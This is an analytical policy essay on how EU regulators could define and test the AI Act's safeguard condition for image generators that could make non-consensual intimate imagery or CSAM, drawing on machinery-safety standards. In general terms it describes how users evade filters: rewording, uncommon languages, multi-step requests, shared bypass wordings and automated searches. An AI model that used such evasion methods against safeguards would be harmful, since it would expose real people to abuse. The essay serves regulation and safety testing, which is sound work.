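# How regulators could define and certify effective safeguards in generative AI

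## What the law requires and what the safeguards are

Safeguards in generative AI are the technical and organisational measures that companies use to stop a system from producing harmful material, or to correct misuse once it is noticed. Generative systems make new images, video, sound or text on request, and a model that can retouch a portrait can usually also make a fake nude image of the person in it. For years the companies that run these models chose their own safeguards and decided whether they worked.

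Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that produce images, videos or recordings of two kinds. The first is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person, made without that person's consent. The second is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated CSAM. The ban always covers purpose-built "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It covers a general-purpose system only if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that "reliably prevent" the prohibited output. This safeguard condition is often called the safeguard exemption. The Act sets no test or pass mark for meeting it.

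A company that misinterprets the requirements can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The size of the firm determines which figure is the maximum, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For most companies it is the higher one, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises it is the lower one, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €700,000. Small mid-caps, the next size class up, do not qualify for the lower maximum under this ban. If a firm outgrows the smaller class while its turnover rises from €40 million to €100 million, its maximum fine would rise from €2.8 million to €35 million.

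### The wording of the ban

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that the EU bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added to that list through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Four of the regulation's provisions are relevant here.

- Article 5(1)(ba) deals with NCII. Nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has freely and explicitly consented.
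- Article 5(1)(bb) does the same for CSAM. It borrows its definitions from a 2011 directive and leaves room for "without right" defences in national law, which can cover police work and the testing of safeguards.
- Article 5(1a) narrows both bans. It contains the safeguard condition for those who supply a system, and a separate condition for those who use one.
- Article 5(1b) takes out edits to existing intimate material that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of the sexual activity. Brightening a picture or replacing its background is no offence under point (ba).

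The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but are not binding by themselves. Recital 12 excludes from the NCII ban cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, and nudes that depict no identifiable person. It also protects clothing try-on tools and medical applications, provided that they expose no intimate parts or have the depicted person's consent. The test is whether the material depicts the person's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way, even if the setting is absurd or the likeness to their actual looks or voice is inexact.

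When an image's legality depends on consent, the image alone cannot show whether it is legal, however carefully the law is drafted. Two identical pictures can differ in legality because one person consented and the other did not. This problem does not arise for CSAM, because its definition does not depend on consent.

The duties fall on providers and deployers, as defined in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses a system at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is therefore not a deployer, and criminal law has to deal with that case. Deployers break the ban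 only if they use a system for the purpose of making prohibited outputs. The AI Act ban works mainly as a product rule, and most of the burden falls on providers.

### The safeguard condition, part by part

A provider can violate Article 5(1a) in two ways. The first is if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited output, in which case the ban applies whatever safeguards the provider has added. Under the Act, the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documentation determine the intended purpose, so an app whose marketing avoids the subject may not meet this test. The ban then applies only if the app meets all of the second test's several conditions.

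The prohibited output must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the way the system is built or presented to users. Foreseeability is now easy to establish, since anyone who releases a tool for editing photographs of people knows what some users will try. Reproducibility is harder to establish, because image generators work partly by chance and return a different picture each time, even for the same request. The Act does not define "reproducible". A result that nobody can obtain again presumably falls outside the ban, but one that appears once in 500 attempts may fall within it, because a user can try 500 times.

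The outcome must also be reachable "without requiring significant technical modification". Rewording a request is not a modification, while retraining the model on a new collection of images clearly seems to be one. Other cases are less clear, such as deleting a filter from a program's code or loading a small add-on trained by someone else. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Recital 12 uses the same phrase to set how strong the safeguards must be. Providers must take account of foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant modification, which includes clever prompts that get around a model's refusals.

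The safeguards themselves must be "reasonable and adequate", and Recital 12 treats the two adjectives separately. Measures must be reasonable for the specific system, which lets a regulator expect different things from a company that runs its model on its own servers and from one that publishes the model for download. To be adequate, measures must align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of a prohibited output. Read literally, the recital requires both, so a provider that installs the same filters as everybody else still fails if they do not work on its system. Measures that were adequate at launch can also become inadequate when the rest of the industry improves.

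Article 5(1a) and the recital differ slightly on how much the safeguards must achieve. Under the article, they have to "reliably prevent" the output. Under the recital, it can be enough to reduce its likelihood sufficiently. The article is binding, but there are good reasons to read it in light of the recital. No known filter stops every attempt, so requiring total prevention would amount to banning capable image tools, and according to the opening of recital 12, the legislators do not want to prevent providers from developing such capabilities. Recital 14 also justifies the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression and the freedom to do business, partly because it requires only reasonable and adequate measures. But the word "reliably" still sets a limit, and a system that blocks most attempts but fails for one user in ten would be hard to call reliable.

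Last, the safeguards have to "correct observed or reported misuse". The text joins this to prevention with an "and", so a provider with excellent filters but no way of acting on complaints would not fully meet the condition. Neither would a provider that deletes images promptly but does nothing to prevent more from being generated. For correction, too, recital 12 makes allowance for how the provider has released the system, and it explicitly mentions open-source releases.

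### From "effective" to "reasonable and adequate"

The Omnibus began as a package to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. Spain proposed adding the new prohibition early in 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working paper of 5 March, records other governments' first reactions. Belgium supported the aim and stressed protection before harm occurs, but did not want the prohibition to delay the Omnibus. Finland objected to new prohibited practices, arguing that they would push adoption closer to the start of August 2026 and that companies needed to know their obligations well before then. Slovenia supported the proposal and warned against duplicating existing EU law.

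Ireland's comment bears most directly on the safeguard condition. It supported a ban on AI systems that "enable the generation" of CSAM and non-consensual intimate content, but also asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. These points are connected because almost any capable image model literally enables such generation, so a ban in those terms would have covered the whole industry unless the drafters distinguished careful providers from careless ones.

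In March 2026, the European Parliament took the position that systems with "effective" safety measures should be spared, based on a joint report by its internal market and civil liberties committees (European Parliament, 2026). Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May. Michael McNamara, who steered the file for the civil liberties committee, said the EU would now have the tools to act if providers failed to address such systems (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). The member states' representatives confirmed the compromise on 13 May (Council of the EU, *Letter sent to the European Parliament*, 2026), and Parliament passed its resolution on 16 June (reproduced in Council of the EU, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The regulation of 8 July replaces "effective" with "reasonable and adequate".

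The change from "effective" to "reasonable" matters because effectiveness depends on whether the safeguard stops the images. Reasonableness also depends on the provider's circumstances, including the cost of the measure, the purpose of the system and how much control the provider keeps. A company whose filter has failed can now argue that installing a better one would have been disproportionate, which would have been difficult under Parliament's wording. But the final text also contains "reliably prevent" and the duty to correct, so results still matter. The compromise standard covers both effort and outcome but doesn't indicate how to weigh them against each other.

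### Who has to prove what

The new wording also changed the structure of the rule. Parliament's version started from a ban and exempted some systems. In the final version, a system without a prohibited purpose is outside the ban by default, and missing or inadequate safeguards are one of the facts that bring it under the ban.

In EU competition law, a 2003 regulation divides the burden of proof explicitly. An authority that accuses companies of a restrictive agreement must prove the agreement, and companies that claim the exception for agreements with offsetting benefits must prove that they qualify. The AI Act has no similar clause for Article 5, so the burden has to be inferred from the structure of the text, which suggests that the authority must show the safeguards to be lacking. The procedure is consistent with this reading. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act,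 must send a company its preliminary findings before it can adopt a non-compliance decision.

How much this helps a provider in practice is less certain, and no judge had yet had to decide the question when the ban took effect. The recital's "demonstrably" assumes that someone, nearly always the provider, holds evidence that the safeguards work. The AI Office can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, make it preserve data, and bring in outside experts. A provider that responds without any test results strengthens the authority's case against it. The AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems. As the European Commission points out, individuals can also go directly to court, where national rules of evidence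 apply.

New guidelines from the European Commission may help providers. The Commission published a draft on the day the ban began to apply and invited comments until 8 January 2027. According to its brief description in the announcement, the draft explains how the bans apply and complements the guidelines on prohibited practices that the Commission issued in 2025. The announcement contains no threshold or test method. The Commission states that the 2025 guidelines are non-binding and that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the EU. If the new guidelines have the same status, a provider that follows them will have a strong argument that it complies, but no guarantee.

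### The safeguards and what they miss

In recital 12, the European Parliament and Council listed examples of measures that safeguards "could include", from data cleaning and refusal training to notice and action mechanisms. None of these measures is compulsory, and the recital does not explain how they work. They differ mainly in when they act.

The earliest safeguard is training-data filtering ("data cleaning" in the recital). An image model learns what things look like from a huge collection of captioned pictures. Before training, the provider runs a program that scores every picture for nudity or sexual content and discards those above a chosen threshold. The provider can also compare the files with lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A model trained on few pictures of naked bodies draws them badly. However, even an accurate filter misses many explicit pictures in a collection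 this large. If 1% of two billion pictures are explicit, a filter that finds 99% of those still leaves 200,000 behind. A stricter threshold removes more of them, but it also removes pictures of swimwear, paintings and medical photographs, which can make the model worse at drawing people in general. Models also combine things they have learned separately. A model that has learned adult nudity from lawful pictures and what children look like from family photographs may be able to merge the two, even though no single picture in its training data was illegal.

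Refusal training changes the model itself. The provider shows it many examples of forbidden requests paired with refusals and adjusts its parameters until it tends to refuse such requests. This suits chatbots, including those that pass image requests to a separate generator. A bare image generator can't reply in text, so engineers may instead alter it to steer away from certain concepts, for instance by drawing a clothed figure whatever the request. Both methods become less reliable as requests differ more from the training examples. An unusual phrasing, a less common language or a request spread over several harmless-looking steps may get through. Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about breast cancer screening.

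Prompt classifiers are separate programs that check a request before the model acts on it. The recital calls them "runtime prompt guardrails". The simplest compare the text with a list of forbidden words; better ones are trained models that estimate the user's intent. Providers often pair them with what the recital calls safe prompt design, meaning standing instructions that the provider adds to each request and the user doesn't see. Because the classifier is separate, the provider can update it within hours of discovering a new way around it, without retraining the model. Its weakness is that it checks only the request, not the resulting image, and innocent words can produce a prohibited picture. In an editing tool, the request also includes the uploaded photograph, and a classifier that reads only the text cannot tell whether the photograph shows an adult, a child or a cartoon.

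Output classifiers check the finished picture before the user sees it. They estimate whether it shows nudity or sexual activity and how old the person appears, and the provider withholds pictures that score too high. Because they don't depend on how the user phrased the request, they are a useful backstop against tricks that fool the earlier layers. They cannot determine whether the person consented, and on their own they cannot tell a real person from an invented one. A provider can partly address this by blocking all nudity in edits of uploaded photographs, but that also stops people from making such edits to pictures of themselves. If a service makes ten million pictures a day, 1,000 of them prohibited, a classifier that wrongly flags one lawful picture in 200 will block about 50,000 lawful pictures to catch those 1,000. Raising the threshold blocks fewer lawful pictures but lets more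 prohibited ones through.

All these measures assess each request separately. Account-level monitoring, which corresponds to "abuse detection" in the recital, looks for patterns over time. If a classifier blocks forty requests from one account and misses the next, it has failed only once, but the account's history suggests that the user was searching for a gap and found it. The provider can then suspend the account and close the gap. It can also restrict use in advance, for example by limiting the number of attempts or reserving photo editing for verified customers. Monitoring usually comes too late to protect the first victim, and a suspended user can open a new account. A provider that sells its model to other businesses may be able to see only those businesses, not their users. When users run a model on their own computers, there is no account to monitor. Recital 12 also requires monitoring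 to comply fully with privacy and data protection law, so a provider cannot keep all its records indefinitely.

The last safeguard is reporting and takedown. Someone reports an image, and the company removes it, acts against the account and, ideally, changes its filters so that the same trick fails next time. This is the oldest of the safeguards and the one with the most evidence against relying on it. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Of these 50, eight, all women, had manipulated images live online, and 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait. The strongest evidence against relying on takedown is that search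 engines still connected the names of 26 members with such sites after the sites themselves had gone.

Shultz and colleagues trace the failure to the design of the EU's existing rules. These rules take effect only after the harm, depend on victims to find and report the material, and impose their strongest duties only on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small and often offshore sites. They also set no fixed deadline for removal, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom now require it within 48 hours. A deadline would shorten the exposure but would not remove copies people had already saved. The provider of the system that made the image also often has no control over the site that shows it.

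Providers therefore stack safeguards, but multiplying their individual miss rates gives the combined rate only if they fail independently. Often they do not, because an unusual request that confuses a prompt classifier tends to produce an unusual picture that confuses the output classifier. Suppose the prompt classifier misses 5% of forbidden requests and the output classifier misses 2% of forbidden pictures. If the failures were independent, one attempt in 1,000 would get past both. If the output classifier instead misses 20% of the forbidden pictures that reach it after the prompt classifier has failed, one in 100 gets past both, even though each classifier still matches its own test results.

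## Writing the requirement with help from machinery safety

Safeguards that each pass their own test can still fail in combination, so a regulator has to write its requirement for the whole system. The Act's wording is too loose for this, because two engineers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" without either being mistaken. A test can establish whether a system meets the requirement only if the requirement states which pictures count as failures, who is trying to make them, how hard they try and how often they may succeed.

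A hypothetical image-editing service lets customers upload a photograph, type the change they want and receive a new picture. The provider runs the model on its own servers and handles 10 million requests a day. If 1 in 1,000 is for a prohibited output, the service receives 10,000 prohibited requests a day and 9,990,000 permitted ones, such as removing a stranger from a beach photograph or showing the customer with shorter hair.

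Designers of industrial machines have dealt with similar questions for decades, because presses and saws need guards that the people working with them often want out of the way. Their main EU law is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. Companies must comply fully by 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to *Stay safe and get compliant* by the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. The regulation sets broad safety goals, and standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supply much of the detail.

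### Which outputs count

The grader, the person or program that decides whether a test picture is prohibited, needs rules that any two graders would apply the same way. For nudity, the European Parliament and Council give most of a checklist in recital 12: the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The word "notably" introduces the list, so the list may be incomplete, but a regulator can adopt it as it stands.

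Realism is harder to put on a checklist. A user can ask for a nude "in the style of an oil painting" and get a lifelike picture of a neighbour with some brushstrokes added. Since the legal test concerns the person's face, voice or body and not the setting, graders can ignore the background and judge whether the body looks believably human. They will still disagree about some pictures. Counting every doubtful picture as a failure makes results easier to repeat but makes the requirement slightly stricter than the law. Passing is then good evidence of compliance, but a provider that fails only on doubtful pictures has not necessarily broken the ban. The extra strictness seems acceptable for a photo-editing tool, since few customers need painting-style nudes of people in uploaded photographs.

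The Act does not define "identifiable" for this ban. EU data protection law, which supplies the Act's definition of personal data, treats people as identifiable if someone can identify them directly or indirectly, for instance by a name or a physical feature. On that reading, a tattoo could be enough. Because users of the example service supply the photograph, the requirement can avoid most of this question by treating every lifelike person in an upload as identifiable, even if the user has cropped out the face. Pictures of invented people made from text alone stay outside the NCII line, as Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann recommend in *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch.

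Graders cannot see consent, so the requirement must use something they can check instead. A tick box for the user is useless, because someone who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate will tick it. A record of consent from the depicted person is better. Under recital 12, systems intended for intimate material must have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating such consent. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would go much further and require consent from the people depicted whenever an app edits pictures of real persons, except in art and satire. Applied literally, that would require a wedding photographer to get consent from every guest in a group portrait before brightening it.

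The example service does not need that much. Its requirement can count any realistic intimate edit as a failure unless the service holds a consent record from the person shown. This is unfair to adults who consent but have left no record, and the provider can decide whether serving them is worth the cost of collecting records. The rule also lets testers use photographs of volunteers, because an edit without a consent record is a failure whatever the volunteer has agreed to.

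Graders must also see the uploaded image next to the result, so they can tell whether the edit exposed the person or only changed the background of an existing nude.

CSAM needs its own definition. The 2011 directive behind the ban also covers people who appear to be children and realistic images of children who do not exist, so identifiability and consent do not matter, and the difficult question is how old the person looks. If graders cannot tell whether a person in a sexual picture is 17 or 20, the requirement should count the picture as a failure. This rule would deny some young-looking adults a lawful use, but the opposite rule would give abusers an easy excuse.

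### Whose behaviour is foreseeable

Machinery law and the AI Act both require manufacturers to plan for misuse. The Machinery Regulation covers uses that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Article 3(13) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, is somewhat circular because it defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in terms of "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". It also covers misuse that may result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A provider therefore has to expect that a user whose request was refused can ask a chatbot for twenty rewordings.

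Machine designers learn which misuses are predictable largely from experience. Where appropriate, their instructions must warn against wrong uses that "experience has shown might occur", and the Commission considers accidents and serious "close calls" when it decides which types of machine need stricter checks. An AI provider can collect more evidence than most machine makers because it has a record of refused requests and can read the forums where, as Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann point out, users discuss new ways around safeguards. A regulator could therefore treat a way around safeguards as foreseeable once it has been public for a week or has appeared in the provider's logs.

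The requirement could instead cover any method that a careful provider would have imagined. That would include unpublished methods, but judgments would be prone to hindsight, because most tricks look obvious once somebody has found them. It is easier to prove that a method was published by a fixed date. However, a fixed date leaves out methods that nobody has published yet, and only testers who look for new methods can fill that gap.

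The user's skill has opposite effects on risk in the two fields. The European Union tells manufacturers, in recital 11 of its machinery rules, to allow for consumers' lack of knowledge and experience, because a beginner is more likely to get hurt. With an image editor, a beginner is the easiest person to stop from causing harm, and the danger grows with skill. The harm also falls on someone other than the user. A worker who disables a guard risks their own hand, which gives them some reason to hesitate, whereas a user who gets around a filter risks at most losing an account.

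### How much effort a safeguard must withstand

The Act excludes outcomes that need "significant technical modification", but a regulator still has to choose whether safeguards must stop only ordinary users or anyone using prompts, however skilled. The lower standard is easier to meet and spares providers from liability for the most skilled attackers. The higher standard protects more victims, but it may be impossible for any capable image editor to meet. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann take a middle position. They would not ban systems whose safeguards users can bypass only with "considerable effort", since nobody can rule out circumvention completely, but they do not specify how much effort that is.

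Machine designers have worked on this question mainly for interlocks, the switches that stop a machine when somebody opens its guard. Workers defeat them, for example by taping down the switch or holding a spare magnet against the sensor. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), from HVBG, then the federation of Germany's accident insurers, estimated how common this is. According to DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, about 1,000 experts contributed, and they estimated that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines had safeguards that were bypassed permanently or temporarily. In *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), however, DGUV describes the result as over a third of all safeguards on metalworking machines, which is a different quantity.

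Eurogip's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question* reports a newer German survey in which the share was lower but still more than a quarter of machines. The decline may be real, but DGUV recruited its 839 respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, and the figure rests on experts' estimates rather than machine inspections. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) also describes bypassing as common despite the standards written to prevent it. If people this often disable guards meant to keep them from injury, regulators should expect many attempts to bypass AI filters that protect others.

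Under ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, designers must consider why a worker might want to defeat one. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, describes a four-step process. The designer first follows the basic rules for choosing and installing the interlock, then checks whether anyone would still have a reason to defeat it. If so, the designer tries to remove the reason, for instance by adding a slow-running mode for adjustments with the guard open. The designer makes the interlock physically harder to defeat only if a reason remains, by mounting the switch out of reach or fitting a coded key. A key with low coding has at most nine variants, so a worker may find a match on a neighbouring machine, while a key with high coding has more than 1,000.

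The standard also describes the defeats a designer must consider as those a worker can manage by hand or with readily available objects, such as tape, wire, coins, or the screwdrivers and pliers already in use around the machine. This replaces a vague amount of effort with a set of objects that a tester can gather. The equivalent for the example service is what an ordinary user has at hand: the website, a few accounts, a translation program, a free chatbot and any wording that others have posted online.

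Requiring that a safeguard take "considerable effort" to bypass leaves open whose effort counts. An expert may spend two weeks finding wording that gets past the filters, but once it is posted, the next person can copy it in ten seconds. The posted wording is then as readily available as the tape someone might use to defeat a machine guard. The requirement should count the copier's effort, because most of the harm comes from copying.

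#### The incentive to defeat a guard

To assess motive, the designer fills in a table of tasks, such as setting up the machine, clearing a jam or cleaning. For each task, the designer notes whether the worker can do it with the guard working and what the worker would gain without the guard, such as speed or a better view. IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, offers a spreadsheet version, and DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* links to a web application for the same purpose. The reasoning, set out in Certifico's *EN ISO 12100*, is that bypassing stops completely only when tampering brings no advantage.

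This puts much of the responsibility on the designer. The trade journal Manufacturing AUTOMATION recounts a talk by Friedrich Adams of Schmersal, a manufacturer of safety switches, who blamed machine builders for the German figures, rather than workers or employers. In his view, the builders had made guarded work so cumbersome that people had a reason to defeat the guard. SHP Online, a health and safety magazine, reports that ISO 14119 aims to reduce the incentive to defeat guards, which means interlocks that do not slow production.

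This diagnosis fits only some users of an image editor. A shop retouching a swimwear catalogue, or a clinic preparing a picture of a surgical scar, has the same motive as the worker at the machine. If the filter keeps refusing lawful edits, these users learn to reword their requests, and anyone can reuse the wording they share. The provider can remove their motive by allowing the lawful edits, but this won't work for somebody who wants a nude picture of a colleague, because that person is seeking the prohibited output itself.

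Reducing wrongful refusals still helps against the second group, because it makes the provider's records easier to interpret. Suppose the filters catch nearly all of the 10,000 prohibited requests a day and wrongly refuse 1 in 200 legitimate ones. Five in six of the roughly 60,000 daily refusals are then of legitimate requests, so a refusal is weak evidence about the user. If the filters wrongly refuse only 1 in 2,000, there are about 15,000 refusals, two in three of them are of prohibited requests, and an account with several refusals deserves attention. The over-blocking rate, the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards refuse, therefore belongs in the safety requirement as well as in the provider's customer statistics.

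### Measures, performance or process

A regulator can write the rule in three ways. It can list measures, such as "install an output classifier". Compliance is then easy to check, and a small company knows exactly what to buy, but the list goes out of date, and a provider can comply by installing a bad classifier. It can set a performance level, such as a maximum bypass rate (the share of attempts, under stated conditions, that yield a prohibited output). Providers may then reach that level however they like, but somebody has to design a good test, and providers will tune their systems to it. Or the regulator can prescribe a process, such as a documented risk assessment that the provider repeats after each major change. A process can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, but a company can follow every step, keep perfect records and still release a system that turns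 photos of people into fake nudes.

Machinery law combines all three. The manufacturer must follow a process of defining the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, and then eliminating or reducing them. The European Union also sets the order in which manufacturers must choose protective measures, which matches the three-step method of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety. Safe design comes first. For example, if a designer can make the gap in a press too narrow for a finger, the gap doesn't need a guard. Guards and protective devices come second and deal with the dangers that remain. Information for users, such as warnings and training, comes last and covers only the risks that guards and devices don't remove, so a manufacturer may not use a warning label in place of a feasible guard.

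In the example service, safe design would include training the model on data without explicit pictures, or offering no edits that replace clothing. Prompt and output classifiers are the guards, and terms of use that forbid NCII are the warning. This warning is weaker than one in a factory, because a machine operator usually wants to avoid the injury, while the abuser intends the harm. Recital 12 lists safeguards without ranking them, so a regulator could usefully adopt the order from ISO 12100. Before relying on a filter, the provider would then have to explain why it did not remove the capability.

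The order needs softening for AI, because filtering the training data can weaken a model without fully removing the danger, whereas narrowing the gap in a press removes it for good. Machinery law makes a related concession when the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet a safety objective, requiring instead that the machine come as close to it as possible. For AI, a duty to consider safe design first and give reasons for rejecting it seems more defensible than a duty to adopt it regardless of the drawbacks.

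#### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 sets numerical reliability levels for the control systems that operate guards. IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, quotes the standard's definition of these performance levels, which run from a to e and describe how reliably the safety-related parts of a control system do their job "under foreseeable conditions". Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning a failure after which the system might not stop the machine when it should. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* gives the ranges from the standard's 2006 edition, and the last column below converts them into years of continuous running.

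| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

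These times are long for a single machine, but many machines together can still have several dangerous failures a year. If 10,000 presses each run for 2,000 hours a year, they run for 20 million hours in total. At level d, their control systems would have between 2 and 20 dangerous failures a year. A failure causes an injury only if somebody reaches into the press while its protection is down.

The designer finds the required level by answering three questions, which Certifico shows as a branching diagram. Is the possible injury slight and normally reversible, or serious? Is exposure rare or short, or frequent or long? Can the person avoid the harm under some conditions, or hardly at all? A slight injury with rare exposure and a chance to escape leads to level a. A serious injury under the same conditions leads to level c. A press that workers load by hand all day, and that closes too fast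 for them to pull back, leads to level e.

A regulator can borrow the order of this reasoning, in which the harm determines the level and the manufacturer then has to reach it. Without such a rule, regulators tend to start from what current products achieve. The three questions transfer poorly. NCII does serious and sometimes lasting damage, requests for it arrive every day, and the victim, who usually knows nothing about the request, cannot avoid it. The same holds for CSAM that depicts a real child. The diagram would therefore put every line of the requirement at level e, which would not help to set priorities. The Commission's criteria for sorting machines into risk categories also include the number of people potentially affected, which would at least separate a service with millions of users from a small tool for architects.

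### Random faults and deliberate attacks

A performance level mainly describes parts that wear out or break by chance. A relay's failure rate doesn't depend on whether anyone wants it to fail, and a failure in one factory usually has no effect on relays in other factories. Filters for image requests fail differently, because users can search for wordings that get through. If a filter misses 1 in 1,000 wordings of a forbidden request, a user who tries one wording will almost certainly fail, but a user who tries 693 different wordings, picked at random, has an even chance of finding one that works. A skilled user needs fewer tries, because they can use each refusal to work out what to change.

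Once somebody has found the gap, the original bypass rate no longer describes the system. With 10,000 prohibited requests a day and a bypass rate of 1 in 1,000, the example service produces about 10 prohibited pictures a day, or 3,650 a year. Suppose one user then posts a wording that always works, and 5% of the people making such requests copy it. That adds 500 pictures a day, although the filter has not changed. If the provider takes 30 days to close the gap, users get 15,000 additional pictures, about four times as many as the service would normally produce in a year. If it takes three days, they get 1,500. For a service like this, the speed of repair can matter more than the measured bypass rate.

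Machinery engineers know that failure rates are a limited measure of safety. The DGUV guide to EN ISO 13849 covers component reliability together with software safety and measures against systematic and common-cause failures. A systematic failure comes from a design mistake and recurs whenever the same conditions do, while a common-cause failure disables several protections at once. Both ideas describe how AI filters fail better than component wear does. A prompt wording that gets past a filter is a systematic failure that someone has deliberately searched for. Two classifiers trained on similar images may well miss the same content, which would be a common-cause failure.

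The Machinery Regulation also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation, where the circumstances and risks make this appropriate. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software, whether legitimate or not. Recital 25 limits the duty to "proportionate measures" for the safety of the product. These provisions set no failure rate for attacks. They did not yet apply in early December 2026, so nobody had experience of enforcing them.

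Engineers turn to separate security standards for this part of the work. Phoenix Contact's *Safety meets Cybersecurity*, a supplier's guide, recommends the technical report IEC TR 63074 and the IEC 62443 series on industrial network security. IEC 62443 grades protection by the kind of attacker it should stop. The lowest of its four main levels covers casual or accidental violations, and the second covers deliberate attacks with simple means and ordinary skills. The top two assume specialist skills, with moderate resources at the third level and extensive resources at the fourth. A regulator writing an AI requirement can likewise attach each number to a type of user.

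Machinery law protects the operator from malicious third parties, but with an image editor the attacker is the operator. The same customer, with a valid account, both defeats the guard, as under ISO 14119, and means harm, as under the Machinery Regulation. The provider therefore cannot treat logged-in users as trustworthy. It can, however, shut out one user without switching off the editor for everyone else, which a machine builder can rarely do.

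The hourly rates do not carry over to generative AI, and neither does the assumption that a rate measured once will hold. The order of protective measures does carry over, because it does not depend on why a guard fails. Regulators can also still describe defeat in terms of the tools at hand, use the incentive table for lawful users, and select a level by harm, although the diagram for selecting it needs different questions.

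### A one-page requirement for the example service

The requirement below sets performance levels for prevention, because having a classifier is little evidence that it works. It prescribes a process for design choices, because no single test can measure them, and requires two specific measures, because an inspector can immediately see whether they exist. Its numbers are provisional until there is a decision about how much misuse society should accept.

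**Scope.** The requirement applies to the complete service as customers use it, with all safeguards switched on.

An **NCII failure** occurs when the service returns a realistic picture of a lifelike person from an upload, or of a real person the user names, with exposed intimate parts or in sexually explicit activity. It counts only if the edit increased the exposure or changed the activity, and the service holds no consent record from that person. Doubtful cases count as failures.

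A **CSAM failure** occurs when the service returns material that meets the 2011 directive's definition, whether or not the child is real. A person whose apparent age is in doubt counts as a child.

**Prevention.**

| User | NCII | CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| Casual: makes a few tries in plain words, or copies a method that has been public for seven days | At most 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds | At most 1 in 10,000 attempts succeeds |
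| Persistent: makes up to 100 tries in a week, with rewording, edits in several steps, extra accounts and help from a chatbot | At most 1 in 20 users obtains any prohibited picture | At most 1 in 200 users obtains any prohibited picture |
| Expert: knows how image models work and automates the search, but has no access to the provider's servers or the model's parameters | The provider detects the campaign within 24 hours and closes the method within 72 hours of detection | The provider detects the campaign within 24 hours and at once switches off the affected function until it has closed the method |

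**Lawful use.** The service refuses at most 1 in 2,000 ordinary legitimate requests. For lawful requests close to the limit, such as those for swimwear, medical pictures and classical art, it refuses at most 1 in 50.

**Correction.** Anyone, with or without an account, can report a picture. The provider blocks a reported method within 72 hours, or switches off the affected function until it does.

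The provider keeps a design record of which capabilities it considered removing, why it kept them, and which lawful tasks give users a reason to work around the safeguards. It updates the record after every major change to the model or the filters.

**Logs.** The provider keeps a record of refusals and of changes to the safeguards for as long as data protection law allows.

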